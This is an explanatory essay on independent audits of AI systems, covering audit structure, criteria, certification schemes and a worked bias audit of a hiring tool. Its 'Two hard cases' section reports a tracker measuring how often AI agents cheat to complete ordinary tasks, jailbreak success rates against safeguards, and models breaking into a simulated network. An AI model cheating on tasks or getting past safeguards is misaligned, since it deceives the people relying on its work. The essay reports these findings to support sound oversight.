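# Independent audits of AI systems: how they work, who oversees them and how auditors are trained

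## What an independent audit of AI is

In an independent audit of AI, an outside party checks evidence about an AI system, or about the company that builds or uses it, against stated criteria and signs a conclusion that other people can rely on. The idea comes from accounting, where investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves and rely on an auditor to do it. People outside an AI company similarly cannot see how it trained a model, which test results it left out, or how its managers decided that the model was fit to release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not solve this, because many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only the conclusion.

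People who work on AI often use the word "audit" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups auditing with several other ways for outsiders to assess or verify a system. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) counts a developer's internal checks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as auditing. In the stricter sense that an accountant would recognise, an audit has seven parts.

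### The seven parts

In an audit of a model that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan, the bank is the auditee. The auditor is a firm that did not build the model and gains nothing if it passes. The readers are the people who will act on the result without being able to check it, perhaps a regulator or a charity that advises borrowers. The target of evaluation is the exact system being examined, such as version 4 of the model as the personal-loans department has used it since March. The criteria are the requirements the auditor judges it against, for instance that an applicant's sex must make no difference to the decision. The evidence might be records of past decisions, the auditor's own tests, internal documents and interviews with staff. The audit ends with a signed conclusion in which the firm states, under its own name and at risk to its reputation, whether the target meets the criteria.

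Criteria are the part that AI audits most often lack. Brundage and colleagues give two jobs to the auditor of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). The auditor verifies the company's own claims, such as how much computing power it used in training, and evaluates its systems and practices against outside standards. Both jobs need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready. Her objection is strong where the risk is loss of control, but much weaker for the bank, since discrimination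 law already gives the auditor something to look for.

Evidence for an audit exists only if the auditee kept it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for the records, logs and access that make an audit possible, and reports that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and slow. The evidence also has to match the requirement. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that aerospace auditors use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. By the same logic, finding no fault in the bank's model would not show that the loan service treats applicants fairly, because a clerk or other software may change the decision afterwards.

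Two audits with all seven parts can still deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much trust an audit deserves.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors in other industries classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation's own staff examine it. They have the best access and can get faults fixed early, but Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders do not find the results credible, partly because organisations rarely share them. In a second-party audit, a customer or another body with an interest in the organisation examines it. Medical device makers audit their component suppliers this way, and a hospital could do the same to a company that sells it diagnostic software. In a third-party audit, a body that belongs to neither side examines the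 organisation.

Only a third-party audit is independent. A hospital that checks its supplier's software has a stake in the result, because it may have spent heavily on the software and want to start using it soon. It also writes its findings for itself, not for the supplier's other customers. Verma and colleagues divide audits only into internal and external, so the hospital's check would count as external under their division even though it is not independent.

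### Where the practice comes from

The older of the two traditions behind the word "audit" is the statutory financial audit, which is required by law. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1856 and brought it back in 1900. In the United States, the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made audits by independent accountants a condition of selling shares to the public.

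The other tradition comes from social science. Researchers who suspected landlords or employers of discrimination tested them without their permission by sending pairs of applicants who differed only in race. They called these tests audits. In the 2010s academics and journalists applied the same approach to algorithms. The best-known case is the 2016 investigation by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, of COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Reporters took the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had gone on to commit new offences. Among those who had not, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score.

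Verma and colleagues describe this as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements could be true at once, and no one had decided beforehand which kind of fairness the courts required of the tool. In the terms above, ProPublica had evidence, a target, readers and no stake in the result, but no agreed criteria.

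Companies then began to examine themselves more methodically. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a framework for internal audits before release. It has five stages: scoping (what the system is for and whom it could harm), mapping (who built it and how), collecting documents, testing, and reflection, when the team weighs the risks it has found and decides what to do about them. Each stage produces written records. An internal auditor can see training data and design decisions that ProPublica could not have obtained, but is not independent of the company.

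*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, published by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues in July 2021, argued for restoring the role of outside auditors. Its twenty authors came from universities, NASA, Microsoft, the reinsurer Swiss Re and other organizations. The paper focused on systems that can kill people or ruin them financially, such as self-driving cars, medical devices and automated trading. It based the audit on three elements.

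- **Prospective risk assessments.** Before a system goes into use, its developer lists what could go wrong, for everyone it might affect, and how to reduce each risk. If the system goes on learning, the developer has to revisit the list as old assumptions stop holding.
- **Operation audit trails.** The system records what it did and in what circumstances, as a flight recorder does. A medical device, for example, would log every keypress with the time and the sensor readings.
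- **Adherence to jurisdictional requirements.** The system has to meet the rules of the place and the sector where it runs. A care robot may fall under a city's privacy rules and national healthcare regulation at once.

In an example from Falco and colleagues, a self-driving car gets a flat tyre, a local garage repairs it, the repair misaligns the sensors, and the car crashes. Without an audit trail that records each step, an insurer cannot work out who was at fault. Insurers therefore have a reason to demand audits before they sell cover, and Falco and colleagues rely on them, along with courts and government agencies, to enforce the audit scheme.

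The weak point is that Falco and colleagues wanted each rule to be binary, compliant or non-compliant, as in financial reporting. They say the US regulator imposed common accounting principles on listed companies in under 18 months from 1973. That makes standard-setting look quicker than it was, since accountants had by then been auditing companies for more than a century. A binary rule works for checking whether a device logs its keypresses, but not for judging whether a general-purpose model is too helpful to criminals, which is a matter of degree. Falco and colleagues also concede that, when they wrote, auditors who misstated a system's safety risked their reputation but faced no legal liability.

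### Neighbouring activities

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. The resulting measurement becomes audit evidence once an auditor has compared it with a requirement and checked how it was produced. Checking how it was produced is easy to overlook. Manheim and colleagues write that OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. They point out that such access can spoil a benchmark even if the company never trains on the material. An auditor would have had to ask about this access before using the score.

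Red-teaming is a search for failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a public contest the AI security startup ran in November 2026, attackers broke through the safeguards of the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and of the least resistant in 11.4%. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little, because the next attacker may be more skilled. In either case, nobody certifies that the safeguards are good enough.

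An impact assessment describes the effects a system might have, and the organisation that plans to use the system usually writes it. The first of Falco and colleagues' three elements is effectively an impact assessment, though they don't call it one. An auditor may later check whether the organisation did the assessment honestly, and the assessment then becomes evidence in the audit.

Certification is a formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. It is normally based on an audit, but a certificate gives only a yes-or-no result, while an audit report can include reasons, limits and partial failures. Notified bodies, the organisations that EU member states designate to check certain high-risk AI systems, both audit and certify. They examine the documentation, may test the system, and then decide whether the system complies.

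An outside investigation, like ProPublica's, is made without the auditee's consent. The investigators can use only the information they can get from outside, but nobody at the company can narrow their questions or delay publication. Such interference is a real danger when access depends on the company's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who grant non-public access today can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

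### Governance, model and application

A 2023 proposal by Jakob Mökander and colleagues for auditing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, distinguishes three things an AI auditor can examine.

An auditor can examine the organisation's governance, including who can stop a release, whether staff follow the written procedure, and what happens when an engineer raises a warning. The evidence comes from minutes, records and interviews. Governance matters because a company can do harm even with a system it uses only internally, and because the people who make the decisions face commercial pressure. Brundage and colleagues mention pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

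An audit can also examine the model itself, including what it can do, how it behaves in tests and what data went into it. Manheim and colleagues point out that an attacker can tamper with training data without leaving a perceptible trace in the finished model, so the auditor may have to examine the training process as well.

An audit can also examine the application in use, meaning the model together with its software, users and setting. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. They begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Engineers had updated the flight-control software without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering its errors. Testing the software alone would not have revealed the lack of training. In a smaller case from AI, which no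 examination of the model's abilities would have predicted, the Argentine financial technology startup Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, disrupting more than 60 accounts.

The uses of AI systems also change after testing. According to Manheim and colleagues, developers assumed until early 2023 that models which only produce text could not carry out multi-step projects. Then a program named AutoGPT carried out such projects by chaining several copies of a model together, which no internal audit had tested for.

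Researchers divide the subject of an audit in different ways. Brundage and colleagues divide a frontier developer's risks among digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and leave out companies that only use someone else's model. They argue, however, that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The work of Davis and colleagues implies that a sound model does not guarantee a sound application, so a report that gives its target as "the AI system" does not make clear which of the two passed.

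### Two hard cases

Gray Swan launched its public tracker on 1 December 2026. The company writes its own tests, runs each new model on them and publishes every result. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat to complete ordinary work. The score is the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

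On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. It was the hardest in a series that AISI had built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, and it had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

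Newspaper readers could be forgiven for calling either of these an audit. Set against the seven parts, they look like this:

| Part | Gray Swan's tracker | AISI's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditee | Missing: the subject is a list of models, not a company that answers to an auditor | Mostly missing: the subject is two OpenAI models, not OpenAI's practices |
| Auditor with no stake | Outside company with business interests in AI security | Government institute |
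| Readers | Businesses choosing a model; developers | Organisations that defend networks; government; OpenAI |
| Target of evaluation | Named releases, in Gray Swan's own test setting | Two named models with cyber safeguards switched off |
| Criteria | Missing: lower is better, with no pass mark | Missing: no requirement that the developer had to meet |
| Evidence | Rates of cheating over 25 scenarios | Repeated attacks on one simulated network |
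| Signed conclusion | Missing: a score | Missing: a finding about capability |

The missing pass mark matters because an average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean a little cheating in every scenario, or cheating in 20% of the runs of one scenario and none in the other 24. A bank whose work resembled that one scenario would find the difference material, meaning large enough to change its decision, but nobody would have to check for it without a stated requirement. Gray Swan's independence is also harder to judge than AISI's. The tracker has an independence policy, but its change log for 2 December includes a credit to Meta on the cheating test and results for a model that bears Gray Swan's own label. Neither entry shows bias, but an auditor would have to explain both.

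AISI's work comes closer. Outsiders cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards by themselves, so OpenAI probably cooperated with the tests, and access beyond what the public gets is part of what Brundage and colleagues want for an auditor. But the tests covered only what the models can do. They did not cover whether OpenAI takes precautions to match those abilities, which is a question about governance, or whether the safeguards hold in public use, which is a question about the application. AISI itself warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards engaged. An audit report would need to state that limit in its conclusion, along with the fact that the network was a simulation. An auditor of OpenAI could still use the results as strong evidence for one of the items an audit would cover.

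### How an audit should lower risk

In theory, an audit lowers risk by detecting problems, deterring carelessness, prompting corrections and informing outsiders. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes a causal chain from a system's development to its effects on the world, with auditors intervening at different links. Auditors can detect faults that the developer missed or had reasons not to look for. They can also deter carelessness, because a company that expects an outsider to read its records may spend more on safeguards early on. Findings lead to correction if someone has to act on them. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, although those were evaluations, not full audits. The published conclusion helps buyers, insurers and regulators distinguish a careful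 developer from one that claims the same care but spends less on it. Much of this depends on which companies take part, because if only careful ones submit to audits, they bear the cost and the companies most likely to cause harm go unexamined.

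## The criteria an audit applies

Two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if nobody has set the criteria for judging it. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the example of customer satisfaction. One auditor might count the complaints that a shop resolved to the customer's stated satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months. A shop whose customers complain, accept an apology and never come back does well on the first measure and badly on the second. An auditor who calls those customers "satisfied" without naming the measure is giving an opinion, possibly an expert one, that readers cannot check and the shop cannot contest.

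Accountants who audit something other than financial accounts, such as carbon emissions or data security, can follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards. *ISAE 3000* lists five qualities that make criteria suitable.

Criteria are relevant when they help the audit's readers make a decision. A hospital choosing software to read chest X-rays learns little from a criterion about the model's score on a medical exam. Criteria are complete when they cover everything that could change the decision, so a chatbot safety criterion that covers only English is incomplete if a third of the chatbot's users write in Spanish. Criteria are reliable when different auditors in similar circumstances would reach similar results. The criterion "The developer shall red-team the model thoroughly" is unreliable because one firm will take "thoroughly"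 to mean two days and another two months.

Neutral criteria do not bias the result. A maker of face-recognition software that specifies well-lit photographs for the accuracy test has biased the result, even if the auditor runs the test impeccably. Finally, readers must be able to understand the criteria. "Expected calibration error below 0.05" is precise, but a charity that advises borrowers needs a plainer version: if the model gives a group of applicants a 20% chance of default, roughly one in five of them should in fact default.

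The IAASB leaves the balance between these qualities to the auditor's judgement, but it rules out vague expectations and requires that readers can see the criteria. ICAEW points out that criteria unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a low one. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor can audit that part and tell readers so. This partly answers Cotra's objection about loss of control. An auditor could still check how much computing power a developer used, provided the auditor stated clearly in the report that it left out the risk many readers care about most.

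### Rewriting "fair"

"The system shall be fair" is a vague expectation. An auditor of the bank's loan model could instead use four criteria, each with a yes-or-no answer. The thresholds are only illustrations.

1. Before version 4 went into use, a named manager approved a written choice of fairness measure, with reasons. Evidence: dated minutes.
2. Over the past 12 months, the approval rate for women was at least 90% of the rate for men. Evidence: the decision log, from which the auditor recalculates both rates.
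3. The model uses neither sex nor first name as an input. Evidence: the list of inputs and the auditor's own inspection of the running system.
4. A member of staff reviewed every contested refusal within 14 days. Evidence: the complaints register and a sample of case files.

Two auditors with the same records should now agree, but the second criterion can miss large differences within a group. Suppose the bank approved 900 of 1,500 men (60%) and 550 of 1,000 women (55%). The women's rate is about 92% of the men's, so the bank passes. Suppose also that 100 of those women were over 60 and the bank approved only 20 of them, while it approved men over 60 at the usual 60%. The bank still passes, even though it approved older women at a third of the rate for men of their age. It could add a criterion for age, but some applicants will always belong to a combination of groups that nobody listed.

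Rewriting "fair" as a testable criterion also means settling a moral question before the audit begins. The second criterion compares approval rates for men and women regardless of income. The bank might reply that the fair comparison is between men and women equally able to repay, which could give the opposite answer. Staff who know the target can also meet it easily, for instance by approving many very small loans to women. These problems are reasons to publish criteria and revise them often, but not to return to the word "fair", which an auditor cannot test.

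### How far researchers agree

Davis and colleagues give some idea of how rarely researchers on AI audits use shared criteria. In November 2024 they searched six academic databases and added 77 documents themselves, for a total of 4,259 documents, a third of which were duplicates. Three reviewers screened the rest and kept 58 on system integration audits, which cover more than the model and include its connections with other software, users and surroundings. They then coded what each document set out to assess.

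The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18. Thirty-eight documents (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an audit rather than applying an existing method. At most two (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

The figure of 33 probably overstates the disagreement, because it counts fairness, lack of bias and non-discrimination separately. But an auditor cannot assume that two papers mean the same thing by any of these words. Even familiar measures cause confusion. One study in the set claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only how well the models performed. The review also covers research better than commerce. Its searches favoured academic work, and it left out the standards of the international body ISO and anything published since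 2024. But accountants have reported a similar problem. In October 2025, *The trust problem with AI*, from CPABC, the accountants' body in British Columbia, described clear and consistent criteria as still emerging.

### ForHumanity's scheme

ForHumanity, a non-profit founded in 2016, has made the fullest attempt to supply such criteria, which it drafts with more than 1,500 contributors. It publishes separate catalogues for different laws, including the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) explains how to apply them.

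An audit under the scheme starts with the boundary of what is being audited, which the auditee sets in its contract with the certification body. The auditee draws a diagram of where personal data enters, moves and leaves, and marks the AI component on it. It also lists the data, including variables that could stand in for a protected trait such as race, and justifies leaving out any neighbouring system. The description must not mislead the public. If a supplier built part of the bank's loan model, that part needs its own certificate. A system that falls under both the AI Act and data protection law must meet both sets of criteria in the same 12 months.

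These rules make it harder to certify only the good part of a flawed system, but the auditee still sets the initial scope. The IAASB suggests that auditors who see only one part of a subject ask whether the company has more important activities with worse results that it is not reporting.

Auditors mark each of ForHumanity's criteria "compliant" or "non-compliant", and what a company must do to comply depends on whether the criterion uses "shall", "should" or "may". "Shall" marks a requirement. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the company can either follow or document why it accepted the risk of not following. "May" marks a free choice, but the company has to record what it chose and the pros and cons. If a criterion read "the bank should test its model on applicants over 60", a bank that never ran the test could still comply by documenting why it accepted the risk. A customer who saw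 only the certificate could not tell whether the bank had run the test.

Every criterion also specifies the type of evidence that will satisfy it. The six types are contracts, correspondence, internal logs or databases, procedure manuals, public documents and physical testing. The auditor may substitute stronger evidence but not weaker, and a high-level policy does not prove that staff follow it. Physical testing can mean watching staff restore a backup, inspecting network traffic or just reading records of past events. Most of this evidence is paperwork, which helps an auditor judge whether an organisation decides carefully and keeps records but is less useful for finding out how often a model goes wrong.

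The criteria vary with local law. ForHumanity upholds gender equality itself, but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not recognise the principle. This leaves moral choices to legislators, but it also means that systems certified in two countries may have met quite different requirements.

ForHumanity writes the criteria and does not audit anyone. A certification body, which needs a licence from ForHumanity and usually accreditation from a national body, runs the audit, decides the result and is liable if it wrongly certifies compliance. Individual auditors who have passed ForHumanity's exams carry out the audit work. The auditee supplies the evidence and is responsible for anything it failed to disclose. It may hire a consultant to help prepare, but the same firm cannot both prepare and audit a client within 12 months.

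The separation is weakest at ForHumanity itself, which trains and examines the auditors, hears appeals against its own criteria and collects fees from the firms that use the criteria. It therefore gains when those firms sell more audits. ForHumanity seeks government approval of the criteria, which would provide an outside check. But its *Independent Audit of AI systems*, a shorter statement of the scheme, also accepts criteria that the market has merely adopted in practice.

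### Four sources of criteria

ForHumanity derives much of its material from law. An auditor can also use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI; AIUC-1, a certification scheme that includes technical tests of AI agents; or a framework that the developer wrote for itself. For a retailer whose AI agent answers customers and can issue refunds, an auditor would ask different questions under each of the four.

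| Source of criteria | Who writes them | A question about the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Does the agent handle customers' data as the law requires? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts working through standards bodies | Has the retailer assessed the agent's risks and put someone in charge of them? |
| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Can a tester trick the agent into refunding a stranger? |
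| Developer's own framework | The company that built the underlying model | Did the developer run the tests it promised before release? |

Law is the most authoritative source of criteria, and the IAASB lets auditors presume that legal criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. But statutes often use vague words like "appropriate". ICAEW's test is whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as following the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to audit against on its own, and the company's managers have to write down how they applied it and why. The auditor then judges the company against both the law and the managers' interpretation. This is practical, but it means the company writes part of the criteria for its own audit.

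ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and whether it corrects mistakes. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that certify against it. ICAEW considers the older information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, unsuitable for assurance until someone converts it into specific objectives for the organisation, and the same probably holds for 42001. Sensiba, an accounting firm, objects that 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba has an interest in this argument because it offers AIUC-1 audits, but the objection is correct, since the retailer could keep an excellent risk register while its agent issued refunds to strangers.

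AIUC-1 tries to cover both the organisation and the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a mix of adversarial testing and structured audit, in which BSI, the British standards body, examines the company's policies and operational controls. In October 2026 AIUC also partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Their offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination in which licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. For the refund agent, the SOC 2 examination could show who can change its permissions, and the AIUC-1 assessment could show whether an attacker can bypass them. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, which matters because the software's behaviour can change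 with each update. The AICPA has also proposed new SOC 2 criteria, and comments close on 15 January 2027, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

AIUC-1 separates roles less than ForHumanity's scheme does. AIUC writes the standard and accredits the auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a process in which AIUC also helps the customer fix gaps and runs the technical tests before the certification audit. ForHumanity's 12-month rule appears to forbid one firm from doing both of the last two jobs.

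A developer's own framework can be the most specific of the four, because the developer knows its models and can set limits for dangers that no legislature has defined. It may also be the only framework available to an auditor. In an accord with the White House, released on 29 September 2026, large AI companies committed to setting up internal controls and having outsiders assess whether they work. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, complains that the accord does not define who may carry them out or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Rigour could also vary if each developer's own controls serve as the criteria.

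### A weak framework, fully kept

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for whether it helps people make biological weapons, and to give the results to a safety committee before release. The tests show that the latest model gives substantial help. The committee meets, notes the results and releases the model anyway. An auditor reads the test logs and the minutes and finds that the developer kept both promises.

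It would be true to report that the developer is "compliant" with its framework, but many readers would take that to mean "safe". Under the IAASB's rules, the auditor should have seen this problem before accepting the work. The criteria are incomplete because they leave out what happens after a bad result, which is what a reader would most want to know. They are also hardly neutral, since the developer wrote them so that no test result could count against it. Criteria written for a single audit are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report. The IAASB advises auditors to consider who chose the criteria and whether the client wants to use the auditor's name inappropriately. An auditor who notices the problem only after accepting the work, and carries on, should give a qualified conclusion (compliant except in a stated respect) or an adverse one (negative overall), depending on how serious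 and widespread the fault is.

But if an auditor refuses the work, the developer can publish its framework without an audit, and nobody outside will learn even whether it ran the tests. A narrow report that reproduced the two promises, and stated prominently that the developer had written them, would at least give critics some evidence. However, a rival that promises ten safeguards, including halting a release after a bad result, and keeps nine of them will have a failure in its report, while the developer that made only two promises will have none. If customers and regulators reward clean reports, developers will learn to promise less.

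It is better for an auditor to give two conclusions, one on whether the developer kept its promises and one on whether those promises are good enough by a standard the developer did not write. These match the two jobs that Brundage and colleagues give the auditor. There is no agreed outside standard for the gravest risks, but an auditor can already check whether a framework sets a limit that a model could exceed, and what it requires the developer to do if one does. The framework with two promises contains neither a limit nor a required response, and an auditor can report that before the science of biological risk is settled.

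## The steps of an audit, worked through on a hiring tool

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The law, Local Law 144, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for a job or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and sets out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

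The bias audit that the law requires is little more than a calculation. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe the other work a full audit would include, from scoping to the published report. They work at BABL AI, which sells audits under the law, so they know the practice but also have an interest in audits that go beyond the legal minimum. The steps below use the example of an invented hotel company that leases a résumé-screening tool from a vendor. The tool reads applications for jobs in the company's New York hotels and recommends whom to interview.

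### Accepting the client

Before signing a contract, the auditor needs to know whether the law applies to the tool. DCWP's rule covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. If the hotel company's recruiters treat the recommendation as one hint among several, the same software falls outside the law. Wright and colleagues point out that two employers with identical models can have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An auditor should watch a recruiter at work before accepting the company's description.

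The auditor also has to be independent of both the employer and the vendor, and needs access to the evidence. Access may be difficult to get because the hotel company doesn't own the tool. According to Wright and colleagues, neither employers nor the auditors they hire typically have direct access to the vendor's software or training data. It makes sense to get the vendor's cooperation in writing before starting. The contract should also specify what happens to a bad result, since the law makes the employer, not the auditor, responsible for publishing it. An auditor could reasonably refuse a client that wants to see the results before deciding whether to publish them.

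### Fixing the scope

The target of evaluation is version 3 of the tool, as the company used it over the past 12 months to choose whom to interview for front-desk, kitchen and housekeeping jobs. The auditor then has to settle what counts as being "selected". Lam and colleagues give the choice between interview rates and hiring rates as an example of a decision that the auditee must justify. Interview rates are the better choice for the hotel company because the tool determines who gets an interview, while hiring rates also reflect what managers thought of the candidates in person.

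The data must normally be historical records of the tool's real use. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the employer may use test data but must explain how it was generated. Several employers that use the same tool may also pool their records and share one audit, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose the hotel company had 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and the tool selected 20% of A and 14% of B, so B's rate was 70% of A's. At the vendor's other clients, it selected 20% of 9,000 applicants from A and 19% of 3,600 from B. In the pooled data, B's rate is 18.5%, or 93% of A's. The hotel company may publish the pooled figure as long as it contributed its own records.

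*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, uses Local Law 144 as its case study. It notes that the law also allows an audit to exclude some historical data, such as data from particular periods, if the public is told. If a faulty update made the tool work badly in March, the hotel company could supply data from April onwards and disclose the dates, and few readers would think to ask about March.

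### Looking for likely failures

An auditor can't test everything and has to decide where a material failure is most likely. Lam and colleagues mention three kinds of risk that EU rules identify for audits of large online platforms. Inherent risk is the chance that a problem arises. It would be high for the hotel company if the vendor had trained the tool on the résumés of past hires who mostly came from group A. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the problem, which is high if nobody there looks at results by group. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The auditor can't change the first two risks but can test more when they are high.

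How recruiters use the software can matter as much as the model. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that displays candidates in pages, and those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. If the hotel company's recruiters rarely open the second page, its auditor should compare both how often the tool recommends each group and how often each group appears on the first page. An auditor who received only a spreadsheet of recommendations would not learn how recruiters use the pages.

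Missing data is another likely problem. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the tool assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, about 9% of the total, and the calculation leaves them out. The rule requires the employer to publish how many there were, but not to find out whether the tool treated them differently. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the groups covered among the problems they met when they built software for these audits.

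### Testing the controls

An auditor examines the procedures meant to prevent or detect a failure (control testing) and what the tool did (direct testing). The auditor needs both, because a sensible procedure may not work, and good results last year may have been luck.

The hotel company says that an analyst in its personnel department compares selection rates every quarter and can suspend the tool if a group's rate falls too low. The auditor first considers whether this control would work if the analyst carried it out as written. Lam and colleagues require a party who is accountable for the risk of bias, has clearly defined duties and can influence changes to the product. An analyst who could only send the vendor a memo would not meet this requirement. The auditor also considers timing, because if the vendor updates the tool every month, a faulty version could reject applicants for almost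 three months before the analyst checks the rates.

Next the auditor checks whether the analyst did the work. Lam and colleagues treat this as a separate criterion, with its own evidence. The auditor could ask for all four quarterly reports, check when the analyst created the files, and read the messages that followed any bad figure. If a control operates too often to check every instance, the auditor takes a sample, but a small sample can easily miss failures. Suppose recruiters are meant to review every rejection but skip 10% of them. An auditor who looks at five randomly chosen rejections has a 59% chance of finding no failure. With 25 rejections, the chance falls to 7%.

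State auditors tested a control at DCWP itself when they examined how it enforced Local Law 144. New Yorkers can complain about a hiring tool by calling 311, the city's information line, and the operator is supposed to pass the complaint to DCWP. The auditors made test calls, and operators misrouted 75% of them, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's written procedures would not have shown how often operators misrouted calls.

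### Testing the outputs

The auditor can test the tool's outputs directly or check tests that the company has done. Lam and colleagues prefer checking the company's tests, which costs less when a company has dozens of algorithms. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves can't judge those tests impartially. This concern is reasonable for a complicated test that the auditor designed, but much weaker for selection rates, which anyone with the records can recalculate. Lam and colleagues concede that testing the outputs directly may protect better against rubber-stamping.

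The hotel company's auditor should therefore get the raw log from the vendor, if the contract gives enough access, and recalculate the rates. The log may be incomplete, which the auditor could check by taking 50 applications from the company's recruitment inbox and looking for each one in the log. Starting from the log would not reveal applications that are missing from it.

The log gives these figures for the year:

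| Group | Applicants | Selected for interview | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| B | 400 | 56 | 14% | 0.70 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.50 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For B it is 14% ÷ 20% = 0.70. Local Law 144 requires these ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations such as Black women.

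The law doesn't require a test of whether chance could explain the gap, but Lam and colleagues' criteria do. The tool selected 256 of the 1,400 applicants in A and B together, or 18.3%. If it had selected from both groups at that same rate, the typical size of a gap due to chance (the standard error) would be:

√(0.183 × 0.817 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.023

The observed gap is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06. Dividing it by the standard error gives z ≈ 2.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time. The auditor can say with some confidence that the tool selected the two groups at different rates, but not why. The ratio of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.92, so the underlying ratio could be above 0.8, a threshold that matters in US discrimination law.

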